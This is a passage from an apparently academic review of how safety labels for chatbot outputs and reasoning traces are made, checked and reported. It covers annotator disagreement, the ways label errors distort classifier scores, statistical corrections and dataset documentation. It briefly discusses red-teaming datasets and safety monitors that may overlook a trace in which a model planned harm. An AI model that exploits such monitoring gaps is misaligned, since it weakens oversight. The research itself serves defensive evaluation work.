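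The raters' written reasons suggest that the guideline's wording, rather than culture, may explain the disagreement. Raters often objected that the chatbot had failed to challenge a biased or abusive message. The guideline said that agreeing with a toxic message was unsafe, and the raters seem to have treated silence as agreement. Some of the DICES raters, who all lived in the United States, made a similar judgment when the chatbot changed the subject. Ajayi and colleagues would have needed a new group of Western raters using the same forms to separate the effect of culture from that of the wording and training.

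GPT-4o's labels agreed more with the original dataset's labels than with the new one's, with an average F1 of 0.71 versus 0.58. A project that used GPT-4o as an annotator would probably reproduce the original dataset's more lenient standard, whatever caused the difference.

### What annotators write when they can explain themselves

In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) collected harm ratings for 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with its prompt. The 637 annotators used a 0-to-4 scale to rate how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it, and they could add a comment.

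Many of the 5,372 comments concerned things the task hadn't asked about. Annotators judged the prompt as well as the image, noting, for example, that a racist prompt had produced a harmless picture. Some saw a distorted face as a technical fault, others as a sign of pain. Annotators mentioned fear 233 times, often about images they hadn't marked as harmful. These counts overrepresent the annotators who wrote the most, since a third wrote nothing and the most prolific 14% produced at least a third of the comments.

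The ratings also differed by group. On average, women rated harm to themselves at 0.98 and men at 0.77, while Black annotators rated it at 1.09 and White annotators at 0.70. All groups expected others to find the images more harmful than they did themselves, with a gap of 0.34 points for White annotators and 0.14 for Black annotators. The group differences in this gap barely changed when the researchers removed images about gender, sex, race or nationality, so annotators weren't simply reacting to pictures of their own group.

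The study also links disagreement to comments about caring for others and about purity, a moral concern related to disgust. That evidence is weaker because GPT-4o sorted the comments by moral theme, and in a test on other text its F1 was 0.54 for care and only 0.24 for purity.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of reasoning traces. The trace datasets described earlier used small panels and don't compare labels by annotators' backgrounds. Time is one obstacle. At the DICES median of two minutes per conversation, 104 people need a total of about 1,200 hours to rate 350 conversations each. At seven minutes per trace, they would need more than 4,200 hours to rate the same number of traces. A smaller study, in which 40 people each label 50 difficult traces, could still be useful and would take about 230 hours, roughly the amount of paid human work that went into WildGuardMix.

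### When a different meaning looks like an error

Two labels can also conflict because they measure different things. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of paired answers, people marked one answer in each pair as "chosen". Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, wanted to train models on pairs of one safe and one unsafe answer, so they had GPT-4o-mini check 43,452 pairs. It judged 82.2% of the chosen answers unsafe.

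"Chosen" marks the safer of two answers, which may both be harmful. Kumar and colleagues describe the labels as effectively inverted, but by their own numbers, only about 0.3% of the pairs had an unsafe chosen answer and a safe rejected one. GPT-4o-mini judged only 2.1% of the rejected answers safe, and the number of pairs that passed the filter implies that most of those were paired with a safe chosen answer. In about 82% of the pairs, both answers were unsafe, so the "chosen" label could still be correct.

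The filter was still necessary for their purpose, because a model trained to prefer the less harmful of two harmful answers may learn to give harmful answers. It left 6,962 pairs, or 16%. But reporting an 82% error rate in PKU-SafeRLHF would blame the annotators for not answering a question they weren't asked. The dataset also grades the severity of harm on three levels, as Suleymanov and colleagues note, and those grades are closer to what a reader looking for safe answers needs.

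Teams can appear to disagree when they reduce WildGuard's three labels, for harmful requests, harmful responses and refusals, to one. Suppose 50 of 100 requests are harmful, and the model refuses 25 of those and complies with the other 25. One team labels an item unsafe if any part of it is harmful and gets 50 unsafe items. Another judges only the response and gets 25. Their labels agree on 75 items, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, even though both teams started from the same three labels for every item. The 25 items they disagree on are all harmful requests that the model correctly refused.

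CourtGuard, the system that Suleymanov and colleagues used for their audit, also loses information this way. It scores a text from 1 to 3 for breaking a policy and from 1 to 3 for practical danger, then adds the scores, and a total of 4 means "borderline". A text that plainly breaks a policy but endangers nobody therefore gets the same verdict as a dangerous text that no policy covers.

### Does a rejected thought count as unsafe?

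In the invented trace about finding a former partner, the model names some places to look before it decides to decline. Annotators could label the trace by what it exposes, by how useful it is to a wrongdoer, or by the model's final decision, and reach different labels without misreading it.

Li and colleagues label ReasoningShield's traces by what they expose, so this trace, which ends in a refusal, falls at the middle of their three levels. The argument for this rule is that a refusal doesn't remove what came before it. Anyone who can read the trace can copy the useful part, and a model trained on the trace may learn it. Annotators can also point to the passage that decided the label, which makes disagreements easier to settle. The main objection is that a strict exposure rule can penalise the reasoning that leads to a well-judged refusal. Also, if nobody outside the company sees the trace,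 the disclosure harms no one directly.

Judging by usefulness avoids some of this, because naming a danger usually gives less help than explaining how to cause it. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) applies this standard to answers. Its annotators scored responses on a ten-point scale, focusing on whether each "would materially help harmful use". A 3 or 4 meant limited leakage or weak help, and a 9 or 10 meant detailed, actionable help. The invented trace would probably score 3 or 4, since most people already know that public records contain addresses.

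However, this standard requires annotators to know more about the subject. An annotator with no background in chemistry may miss the one detail that makes a vague description usable, and may overrate the danger of a long passage of common knowledge. The standard also fits some harms badly. An insult doesn't help anyone do anything, and a chatbot that encourages a distressed user to stop eating isn't assisting a wrongdoer.

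If annotators judge by outcome, the invented trace is safe because the model refuses. Kim and Kumar's argument for letting models explore harmful interpretations supports this standard, which also matches what most users of closed services receive. But the standard makes the trace label almost a copy of the answer label. A monitor trained on such labels would learn to ignore a trace in which the model planned something harmful but happened not to do it, even though that trace might be the only warning before a worse case. Outcomes are also harder to define for agents, which may act several times before they finish.

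Exposure seems the best default for traces that other people will read or train on, provided the guideline distinguishes naming a danger from giving usable detail, but it shouldn't be the only thing recorded. *HarmThoughts* has separate sentence labels for supplying harmful knowledge and for ethical deliberation, so a reader can see that a trace contains both. Annotators who can give only a single verdict have to decide which matters more, and many of their disagreements may be about that choice.

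### One label or the full distribution

Most datasets settle disagreements by majority vote, which cancels out many slips and produces the single label that most training and scoring methods expect. Several people Harvey and colleagues interviewed believed that some of their items were genuinely ambiguous, but they still needed one gold label for each.

With a small panel, the vote on a contested item depends partly on who happens to be on the panel. If 40% of qualified annotators would call a trace unsafe, a panel of three will label it unsafe about 35% of the time, and two such panels will give it opposite labels about 46% of the time. A panel of 104 would almost always label it safe, but the trace would then have the same label as one that nobody objected to.

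Majority votes can also hide a consistent minority view. For most demographic groups in the DICES dataset, Oesterling and colleagues found rules that identified conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. Training a classifier on the majority labels would leave out those objections.

*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that datasets should keep the variation in annotators' labels. If a dataset records what share of annotators chose "unsafe" for each item, a children's service can block everything that at least 20% labeled unsafe, and a research tool can set a higher threshold, without either paying for new labels.

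A distribution is less reliable when the sample of annotators is small or unrepresentative, though. Three annotators can produce only four values (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1), and even with 104 annotators the 40% has a margin of error of about nine points. Nearly half of the 104 DICES raters belonged to Generation Z, so the percentages don't describe the American public.

A distribution of labels mixes the causes of disagreement. If 40% of annotators disagree with the majority, they could have a considered objection, have misread the task, or have stopped reading. Some questions also shouldn't be decided by the share of votes. If one chemist recognises a working method in a trace and nine other readers don't, the 10% figure badly understates the danger.

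Keeping every label is therefore better than keeping only the majority's, but someone still has to decide how to use them. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of underrepresented groups to those learned from the majority, so that an objection from any group is enough to label a text unsafe. This protects minorities from being outvoted, but it can only make the standard stricter. In DIASAFETY, 976 of the 1,095 dialogues (89%) would count as unsafe if an "unsafe" label from either the original raters or the new panel were enough.

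## What wrong labels do to classifiers and test scores

On a safety test in which one label in ten is wrong, a perfect classifier scores 90%. When classifiers' mistakes are unrelated to the mistakes in the labels, their scores are too low, but they usually still rank in the right order. A classifier that shares mistakes with the labels can score too high and rank above a better one.

### When the errors are unrelated

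With two labels, a classifier matches the test when it and the label are both right, or when both are wrong. If a is the classifier's true accuracy, e is the share of wrong labels, and the errors are independent:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With e = 0.10, a classifier that is truly 95% accurate scores 86% (0.855 + 0.005), and one that is 90% accurate scores 82%. The formula can also be written as e + a(1 − 2e), so wrong labels shrink every gap between classifiers by the same factor, here from five points to four. The order doesn't change, but a team needs about 1.6 times as many test items to detect the smaller gap with the same confidence.

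*XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety benchmark that covers several countries, used a simulation to test how wrong labels affect model rankings. The researchers randomly flipped their model judge's labels 1,000 times, at error rates up to double those they had assumed. The rankings barely changed, with average rank correlations between 0.93 and 0.98. The researchers note that this doesn't rule out systematic bias.

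Random label errors lower a classifier's measured F1 more when unsafe traces are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 traces are unsafe and a random 2% of the labels are wrong. About 19 safe traces are then labeled unsafe and one unsafe trace is labeled safe, so 68 traces are labeled unsafe in total. A perfect classifier flags the 50 unsafe traces, 49 of which are labeled unsafe. Its measured accuracy is 98%, but its measured recall is 72% and its measured F1 is 83%.

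### When the classifier learned from the labeller

If errors aren't independent, the calculation needs one more quantity, the share of items on which the classifier and the label are both wrong. Calling that share b:

measured accuracy = a − e + 2b

The table applies this to a test with 10% wrong labels.

| True accuracy | Errors the classifier shares with the labels | Measured accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
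| 95% | Only by chance | 86% |
| 90% | Only by chance | 82% |
| 90% | Half of its errors | 90% |
| 90% | All of its errors | 100% |

If half of the worse classifier's errors also appear in the test labels, it scores four points higher than the better classifier. This overlap can occur when the same model labelled both the training data and the test data.

Classifiers learn the errors in their labels. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on labels from larger ones. RoBERTa did badly on the same rare categories as its labeller, and extra model-labelled data helped it less than extra data with gold labels would have. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports a related effect in which models that judge answers favour models trained on data from the judge itself or a closely related model.

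Test scores for rare harms are especially vulnerable to wrong labels. In *MultiSoc-4D* (Pramanik, Antu and colleagues, 2026), four chatbots labelled Bengali social media comments and were told to answer "no" when unsure whether a comment was hateful. They marked 1.85% of comments as hateful, compared with 9.2% in a reference set calibrated by people. A program that always answered "no" would be about 98% accurate on a test that used the chatbots' labels.

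### How much of the HarmThoughts gain is imitation?

Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled almost all the *HarmThoughts* sentences for training and testing. The best classifier was a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, fine-tuned on Claude's labels. It reached a macro F1 (the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the 16 labels) of 0.64 and an accuracy of 77.2%. The best model without fine-tuning, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached a macro F1 of 0.56 and an accuracy of 69.6%.

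The fine-tuned model's whole lead over Gemini could come from imitating Claude's mistakes. Suppose Claude mislabels 15% of the sentences, which is plausible because pairs of human annotators disagreed on roughly 16% to 21% of them. Suppose also that on the mislabeled sentences, the fine-tuned model repeats Claude's label 50% of the time and gives the right one 20% of the time, while Gemini repeats Claude's label 20% of the time and gives the right one 50% of the time.

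| Share of all sentences | Fine-tuned 3B model | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matches Claude where Claude is right | 69.7% | 66.6% |
| Matches Claude where Claude is wrong | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| Score on Claude's labels | 77.2% | 69.6% |
| Right where Claude is wrong | 3.0% | 7.5% |
| True accuracy | 72.7% | 74.1% |

Only the scores on Claude's labels were measured. The rest follow from the assumptions. Under those assumptions, most of the small model's lead is genuine if Claude mislabels 5% of sentences, but the lead disappears once Claude mislabels about 13%.

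Besides mistakes in the labels, fine-tuning teaches a model things like where one label ends and the next begins. Gemini's macro F1 rose from 0.51 to 0.56 when its prompt included examples, so unfamiliarity with the labels probably explains part of its deficit. Training on Claude's labels wasn't enough by itself to outscore Gemini, since fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa scored 0.48 and 0.50.

Some of what the small model learned may raise its score without making it better at interpreting sentences. Claude had the whole trace, but the classifiers treated each sentence independently, so they couldn't use whether a warning led to a refusal or to harmful help. That outcome decides between "risk acknowledgement" and "performative safety". Unlike an untuned model, a fine-tuned one can learn from the training labels that Claude chose the first over four times as often as the second, and favor it when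 guessing.

The comparison is also weak because the two scores probably come from different sets of sentences. According to the paper, all the models were scored on the same held-out sentences, but the reported count for Gemini covers nearly the entire dataset (54,208 of 56,931 sentences).

Human-labelled test data would settle most of this. People could label about 50 traces (some 2,800 sentences) kept out of training, without seeing Claude's labels. If the small model still led by about eight points, fine-tuning would have taught it the task. The sentences where people and Claude disagreed would be the most informative, because researchers could count how often each classifier matched Claude's label. The 691 sentences people have already labelled are a poor substitute, since Claude worked from examples drawn from them and the traces they come from may be in the training data. Even 50 new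 traces would contain only about 15 examples of the rarest label, so accuracy would be a steadier measure than macro F1.

It matters that people label those traces without seeing a model's labels. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against labels from people working alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's F1 was 0.44 against the unassisted labels but 0.62 against GPT-4's own labels. The task was sorting interview quotations by topic, not judging safety, but the Llama result suggests that one model's labels can also inflate other models' scores, including those of untuned models like Gemini.

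### What happened to scores when researchers corrected the labels

A reversal like the one in the table has happened on another task. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) used language models to find wrong labels in four datasets about whether a text agrees with its source. Experts then relabelled the disputed items. The researchers ranked nine models by ROC AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive item above a random negative one. After the relabelling, GPT-4's score rose from 0.81 to 0.93, which moved it from third place to first. The score of DeBERTa-v3, a small model fine-tuned on the faulty labels, fell from 0.84 to 0.80, which moved it from second place to eighth.

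The small model, DeBERTa, had learned the labels' bias. Among items whose labels were wrong, the right answer was "consistent" 58% of the time, but DeBERTa gave that answer only 36% of the time. The selection of items favoured GPT-4, because experts reread only those on which GPT-4 and PaLM 2 together disagreed with the label. This can't fully explain GPT-4's gain, since Llama 3 and Mistral also gained 12% to 15% and had no part in the selection.

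*HaloGuard 1.0* gives the clearest before-and-after figures for safety classifiers. After the team corrected the labels, its smaller classifier's F1 rose from 0.909 to 0.953, and the share of harmful requests it missed fell from 9.5% to 3.1%. But the team rescored only its own classifiers. The strongest rival averaged 0.870 on the original labels and might have gained as much, so the corrected scores don't show how the classifiers rank against it.

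Rereading only a classifier's failures also means that corrections can raise its score but never lower it. The classifier that is 90% accurate and shares half its errors with the labels scores 90%. A perfectly fair auditor who rereads its failures will find that half of them are label errors and raise the score to 95%. This is 5 points above the true accuracy because the auditor did not reread the items that the classifier and the label both got wrong.

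*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) measured how correcting the labels in image benchmarks changes models' accuracy. When the researchers accepted additional right answers but kept the original labels, the best model's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. When they also stopped giving credit for matching wrong labels, on a set of relabelled images, the same model's accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. Of its answers previously marked wrong, 26% were now marked right, and 13% of those previously marked right were now marked wrong. The ranking of the models changed little, with a Kendall correlation of 0.90, so about one pair of models in 20 swapped order.

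Rankings aren't always so stable. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected the labels in a test of whether models can tell which objects are in a picture, and some models with the best original F1 scores dropped to the bottom. Neither image study shows how correcting labels would change safety rankings, but together they suggest that the pattern of label errors matters at least as much as their number.

### Training on corrected labels

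Correcting a training set helps most when its errors follow a pattern, because the classifier learns that pattern. Random errors do less damage because they don't push the classifier in a consistent direction. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) reports that a small classifier lost only 0.81 points of F1 for every 10% of its training safety labels flipped at random, and still scored 80.56 with 30% flipped. At that rate, correcting random errors in 5% of the labels would raise F1 by less than half a point.

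Nahum and colleagues removed or flipped training labels that contradicted language models' high-confidence predictions. Compared with training on the original labels, this improved performance on the expert-corrected test by up to 4%. Removing or flipping the same number of random labels gave no such gain. Zhu and colleagues also report that correcting labels in safety data improved classifiers.

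Wrong test labels can hide an improvement in a classifier. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) found no gain from cleaning the training labels for a classifier that predicts which apps Google will remove. The suspected errors were under 1% of the data, and many of the items removed in cleaning were difficult cases the classifier needed. The test labels were not corrected, so a correct prediction would still count as an error wherever the test label was wrong.

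In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had people relabel 1,275 deliberately difficult prompts from WildGuardMix. The new labels matched the old ones on 72% of the prompts. Most of the mismatch may reflect how hard the prompts are rather than errors in the old labels, because the annotators also disagreed with each other. Their kappa was only 0.55, which implies about 78% agreement if the labels were evenly split.

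Training on these prompts raised the average F1 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model across five safety tests from 0.749 to 0.792. WildGuard, trained on tens of thousands of items, scored 0.804. The Llama model's result is impressive for so little data, but better labels may not account for all of the gain, because the annotators also described each user's intent and the model learned to predict it. Training the same model on the same prompts and intent descriptions, but with the old labels, would isolate the effect of the better ones.

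*Protect* (2025) reports a larger intervention, in which a teacher model changed about 21% of the labels before the team trained its safety classifiers. Many of the changes removed flags that the teacher classified as false alarms. If the teacher was too lenient, the classifiers learned the same leniency, which would raise their scores on a test relabelled by that teacher.

### Correcting a reported rate of unsafe output

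Studies often use a classifier to estimate how much of a model's output is unsafe. A small human-labelled sample can correct that estimate. Two numbers are needed: sensitivity, the share of unsafe outputs that the classifier flags, and specificity, the share of safe outputs that it leaves alone. The flagged outputs are then a mixture of real detections and false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

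Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for language models used as judges:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a classifier flags 12% of outputs and has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the corrected rate of unsafe outputs is 0.07 / 0.85, or 8.2%. In 10,000 outputs, about 824 would be unsafe. The classifier would flag 741 of those and 459 safe ones, which gives the observed total of 1,200.

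The precision of the correction depends on how precisely sensitivity and specificity are estimated. If sensitivity were estimated from 100 unsafe outputs and specificity from 200 safe ones, the 95% interval would run from about 5% to 12%. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, because most outputs are safe and a small change in the false-alarm rate affects thousands of them. With 1,000 safe outputs, the interval would narrow to about 6.5% to 10%. If the estimated specificity fell below 0.88, the corrected rate would be negative. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of four corrected rates for one catalogue were negative because the specificity was estimated from three labels.

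How a team chose its human-labelled sample also matters. Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge for all their harmful-response rates. To check it, two of the researchers labelled 100 responses it had classified as unsafe and 100 it had classified as safe, without seeing its verdicts. The judge was right on 93% of the responses, but 13 of its 14 errors were unsafe responses it had classified as safe.

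Suppose the judge flags 10% of a model's responses and errs at those rates. People would find 99% of the flagged responses unsafe, and 13% of the rest. The true rate would be 0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.13 = 21.6%, more than twice the reported rate. Correcting the reported rate with the sensitivity (88%) and specificity (99%) measured on the 200 responses would give only 10.2%, because half of that sample was flagged, compared with a tenth of the model's responses. Because the 13% is uncertain, the true rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 29%.

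People still need to read unflagged outputs, even with a stronger judge. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), people found 10 harmful responses that a safety judge had confidently passed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both caught the same one and missed the other nine.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a small set of human labels with a large set of model labels without estimating sensitivity and specificity. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the formula for a refined version, PPI++:

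estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (flagged rate overall − flagged rate in the sample)

The weight λ determines how much the estimate relies on the classifier. At λ = 0 the classifier has no influence, and at λ = 1 the formula is the same as the original method. PPI++ uses the value that makes the estimate most precise.

Suppose people label 500 of the 10,000 outputs, chosen at random, and find 8.6% unsafe. The classifier flags 12.4% of those 500 but 12% of all the outputs. The sample therefore seems to contain slightly more suspicious outputs than the full set, so the estimate should come down a little. With λ = 1, it is 8.6 + (12 − 12.4) = 8.2%. For a classifier as accurate as the one above, the best λ is about 0.58, which gives 8.4% with a margin of about 1.7 points. The human labels alone would have a margin of 2.4 points, and people would need to label nearly 1,000 outputs to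 match the combined estimate's margin.

This works only if the human-labelled outputs are a random sample of the outputs whose rate the team wants to estimate. A team can oversample flagged outputs if it weights each label by the inverse of its chance of selection. The usual margins of error also assume independent items, so they need adjusting when sentences come from the same trace. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) rejected a separate audit of 288 items as a source of corrections because there was no good reason to think that the errors there would carry over.

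PPI++ needs new human labels for every model tested. A Rogan–Gladen correction can reuse the same labels if the classifier's sensitivity and specificity are the same for each model's output. That assumption is risky for reasoning traces. In the ReasoningShield pilot, WildGuard did much worse on Claude's traces than on Grok's, so a correction calibrated on Grok's traces could badly understate how much harm WildGuard misses in Claude's.

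## What a dataset should report about its labels

A reader who wants to correct a classifier's score for label errors needs to know roughly how many labels are wrong, in which direction, and how the team chose the items it checked. Papers on safety datasets rarely report all of this. Few rules require this information, and the standards with the most useful questions are voluntary.

### What existing standards require

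Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed the best-known template for describing a dataset. They took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics and test results. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators explain why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, and how others should use it. They should also describe any errors or sources of noise, report who did the work and what they were paid, and explain how they validated anything they inferred, such as "model-based guesses for age or language". The advice on validation predates the use of language models as safety annotators, but it also applies to labels from Claude or GPT-4.

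The datasheet template has no question about agreement between annotators. Gebru and colleagues say their questions are neither complete nor prescriptive, and they expect dataset creators to modify them or leave some out. They also say datasheets aren't meant to track provenance or versions, or to prove what a dataset contains. A team could complete a datasheet honestly without recording which model produced which label.

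Other templates cover annotators in more detail. Data statements, which Bender and Friedman proposed for language datasets in 2018, include the annotators' backgrounds. *Data Cards* (2022) has fields for the number of annotators, their pay, location and gender, and whether they are professionals, trained for the task or untrained.

*Healthsheet* (2022), a version of the datasheet for medical data, is closer to what safety datasets need. It has questions on who assigned the labels, which guidelines they followed, how many people labelled each item and how well they agreed. It also has a question on what proportion of the data has gold-standard labels, such as a biopsy-confirmed cancer diagnosis, rather than labels computed from other records. The equivalent for safety data is the proportion labelled by humans.

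The most detailed standard for reporting agreement, the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS; Kottner et al., 2011), also comes from medicine. Researchers who follow it describe the raters, state whether they worked independently, and report the uncertainty of each coefficient. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) call GRRAS a good start but note that it covers only one aspect of quality and may need adapting for language data. They found no checklist for annotation quality as a whole.

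Conferences can enforce rules because they decide which papers to accept. The Association for Computational Linguistics has authors complete a checklist on responsible research when they submit a paper. Its questions about annotators cover their instructions, recruitment, pay, consent and background, but not how much they agreed with one another. Authors must answer, but they can answer "no" and explain why. In 2025, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS began requiring a machine-readable description of each new dataset in a format called Croissant. An extension to Croissant has fields for the number of labels per item, disagreement between annotators and automatic labelling tools. Those fields are optional in the format and mostly hold free text, so a vague sentence is enough to fill them.

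The EU AI Act is binding law, but it applies to research datasets only indirectly. Under Article 10, providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must manage how they annotate and label their data. The data must be as free of errors as possible, but the article sets no error rate or agreement threshold. Separately, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, using a template the European Commission issued in 2025. The template has a part on synthetic data, but it describes the training data in broad categories, so a company that trained a model on GuardZoo wouldn't have to disclose who decided the labels.

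Klie and colleagues also examined what teams do in practice by reading 591 papers that introduced text datasets, 314 of which reported human annotation or validation. They judged quality management to be good in most of the papers but subpar in 30%. Papers often gave an agreement figure without interpreting it, and many estimated agreement or error rates from samples too small to support a conclusion. Few mentioned training annotators or running a pilot.

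Klie and colleagues could judge only what the papers reported, so some of the teams they rated poorly may have worked carefully without describing how. A reader deciding whether to trust the labels can't tell those teams from careless ones. The survey also predates datasets of reasoning traces, and nobody seems to have published a comparable count for them.

### A 2022 datasheet that called its labels noisy

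Anthropic published an early safety dataset with a full datasheet. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 crowdworkers tried to make language models behave badly in 38,961 conversations. After each conversation, the crowdworker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. A model separately scored how harmless the replies were. Under the datasheet's question about errors and noise, Ganguli and colleagues describe both the model's scores and the human ratings as "inherently noisy". They store the two in separate columns, so users can tell them apart.

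The paper also shows how noisy the human ratings are. Three reviewers re-rated each of 1,000 conversations. Fleiss' kappa among the reviewers and the original crowdworker was 0.32 on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success (3 or 4) or failure, and to 0.55 when they left out the original crowdworker.

Some of the rise from 0.32 to 0.49 probably comes from the formula, because a 3 and a 4 count as a disagreement on the five-point scale but as a match on the two-point one. The further rise to 0.55 suggests that people who attacked a model judged their success a little differently from people who read the conversation afterwards. The researchers reported all three figures and how they calculated them, so a user who plans to train on the crowdworkers' ratings can consider both points.

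They also report that about 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Without that detail, a reader would assume the ratings reflect the standards of more than 300 people.

### "Guarding with Judgment"

*Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent account of labelling in this field. Its dataset is for safety classifiers that handle both images and text. The main label is one of four actions: "allow" if the model can help as usual, "warn" if it should add a warning or restriction, "review" if something needs checking first, and "refuse" if it shouldn't help. For example, if a user asks for the elevator and the photograph shows a fire, the right action is "warn". If the user asks about a fire extinguisher whose label is illegible, the right action is "review".

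Two people from a pool of five labelled each case without seeing each other's choice or using a language model. They agreed on 23,787 of 27,819 cases (85.51%), with a Cohen's kappa of 0.755. He and colleagues report kappa separately for requests (0.754) and candidate answers (0.756), which is what the pilot study for ReasoningShield lacked for answers and traces. They also publish how often the annotators agreed on each action and how often they split between each pair of actions. Readers can use those counts to calculate agreement for each action:

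agreement on an action = 2 × both chose it / (2 × both chose it + only one chose it)

This is the chance that one annotator chose the action if the other did. The first two columns below come from the published counts, and the last two are calculated from them.

| Action | Both chose it | Only one chose it | Agreement on the action | Kappa for the action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allow | 15,344 | 2,247 | 93% | 0.83 |
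| Warn | 2,974 | 2,972 | 67% | 0.60 |
| Review | 2,256 | 1,496 | 75% | 0.72 |
| Refuse | 3,213 | 1,349 | 83% | 0.80 |

The overall agreement of 85.51% comes mostly from cases that both annotators labeled "allow". When one annotator chose "warn", the other chose something else a third of the time. The most common disagreement was between "allow" and "warn" (1,468 cases), while only 82 cases were split between "allow" and "refuse". The annotators therefore rarely reached opposite conclusions, but they often disagreed about whether a risk was worth mentioning.

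Readers can also use the counts to answer questions that He and colleagues didn't ask. Someone who needs only a two-way label can combine "allow" with "warn" and "review" with "refuse". With the labels combined this way, the annotators agreed in 91.8% of cases, with a kappa of about 0.78. Readers can't make the same conversion from three levels to two for ReasoningShield.

He et al. report 90.99% agreement between "warn" and "review", which makes agreement look higher than it was because the figure covers only cases in which both annotators chose one of those two actions. It leaves out 3,432 cases in which one annotator chose "warn" or "review" and the other chose "allow" or "refuse". With those cases included, agreement is 57%. Readers can work this out only because the paper includes the full set of counts.

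He and colleagues sent 4,964 cases to adjudication. The two people had disagreed on 4,032 of them, and on the other 932 they had agreed with each other but not with a language model that labelled the cases separately. A sixth person and a second model each proposed an answer, and three people who hadn't labelled the case voted on the proposals without knowing which came from the model. Hiding the source is a sensible precaution, since voters might otherwise defer to the model or dismiss it.

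The paper's account of annotation doesn't include how many of the 932 labels changed. That number would help show whether the model was catching human mistakes or mostly making its own. Nor did anyone recheck a sample of the 22,855 cases on which both people and the model agreed, so any error all three shared would still be in the data. The agreement figures also lack confidence intervals. If the cases were independent, the margin of error on 85.51% would be about 0.4 percentage points, but many are variants of the same situation, so the true margin is wider.

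### Eight things to report

The errors and ambiguities in earlier datasets suggest a short list. A team should report:

1. Which person or model produced each request, trace, answer, label and justification, with the prompt if it was a model. An overall human-labelled share doesn't tell users which items to trust or relabel.
2. What the annotators could see when they decided, including the answer, any images and any label that a model had suggested. People tend to adopt suggested labels, and a polite refusal in the answer can make a trace look safer.
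3. Agreement between independent labels, before any discussion, for each label separately and with an interval. The 67% agreement on "warn" rests on thousands of cases. If it came from ten cases in which at least one annotator chose "warn", the interval would run from about 33% to 89%.
4. How often each label occurs, both in the annotators' original choices and in the final data. Without these frequencies, readers can't convert between raw agreement and kappa, or estimate how many of the "unsafe" labels are likely to be wrong.
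5. How many items the team removed, at what stage and why. Dropping disputed items raises agreement and leaves a test that is easier than real use.
6. How many labels went to adjudication, who settled them, and how many changed. A "gold" label that three people chose independently is better supported than one that a single adjudicator picked after a split.
7. The error rate in a random sample that people relabelled without seeing the existing labels. The sample must include items that nobody disputed, because the errors that annotators share are among them.
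8. Which version of the guideline each label follows. Klie and colleagues recommend labelling in batches and revising the guideline between them, so early labels may follow rules that the team later dropped. Datasets change too: ATBench has had a 500-record release and a 1,000-record release, and scores on the two aren't interchangeable.

A simple dataset needs only a short report, as this invented example shows. Four open models wrote 2,000 traces in response to human-written requests. Two people labelled every trace safe or unsafe under version 3 of the guideline, seeing the request and the trace but not the answer or each other's labels. They agreed on "unsafe" for 300 traces and "safe" for 1,560, and disagreed on 140. A third person decided those 140 and labelled 80 of them unsafe. The team had removed 12 unreadable traces before labelling and removed none afterwards. A separate panel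 then relabelled 300 random traces blind and found nine errors, or 3%, with an interval of 1.6% to 5.6%.

From that paragraph, a reader can calculate that raw agreement was 93%, agreement on "unsafe" was 81%, and kappa was about 0.77. Of the 380 unsafe traces in the final data, 80 depend on one person's casting vote. The team could add an interval for each agreement figure with a few lines of code.

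A team can report most of the list by releasing a file with one row per judgment instead of one label per item. Each row would hold the item, the part judged, an arbitrary code for the annotator, the label, the guideline version, the stage (independent or revised) and whether the annotator had seen a model's suggestion. Judgments by model annotators would go in the same file. Chacón Menke and colleagues already record which model assigned each label, and the file would extend that practice to people. Anyone could then calculate the agreement coefficient they prefer.

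### How four datasets compare

The table applies the list to the papers for four datasets whose procedures appear in earlier sections.

| What to report | ReasoningShield | *HarmThoughts* | GuardZoo | ATBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of each part | Mostly; no count of training labels that people decided | Yes | Totals for labels; source dataset for texts | Yes, in outline |
| What annotators saw | Partly; unclear for disputed training traces | In full for the model, partly for people | Partly; unclear if they saw the models' votes | Yes |
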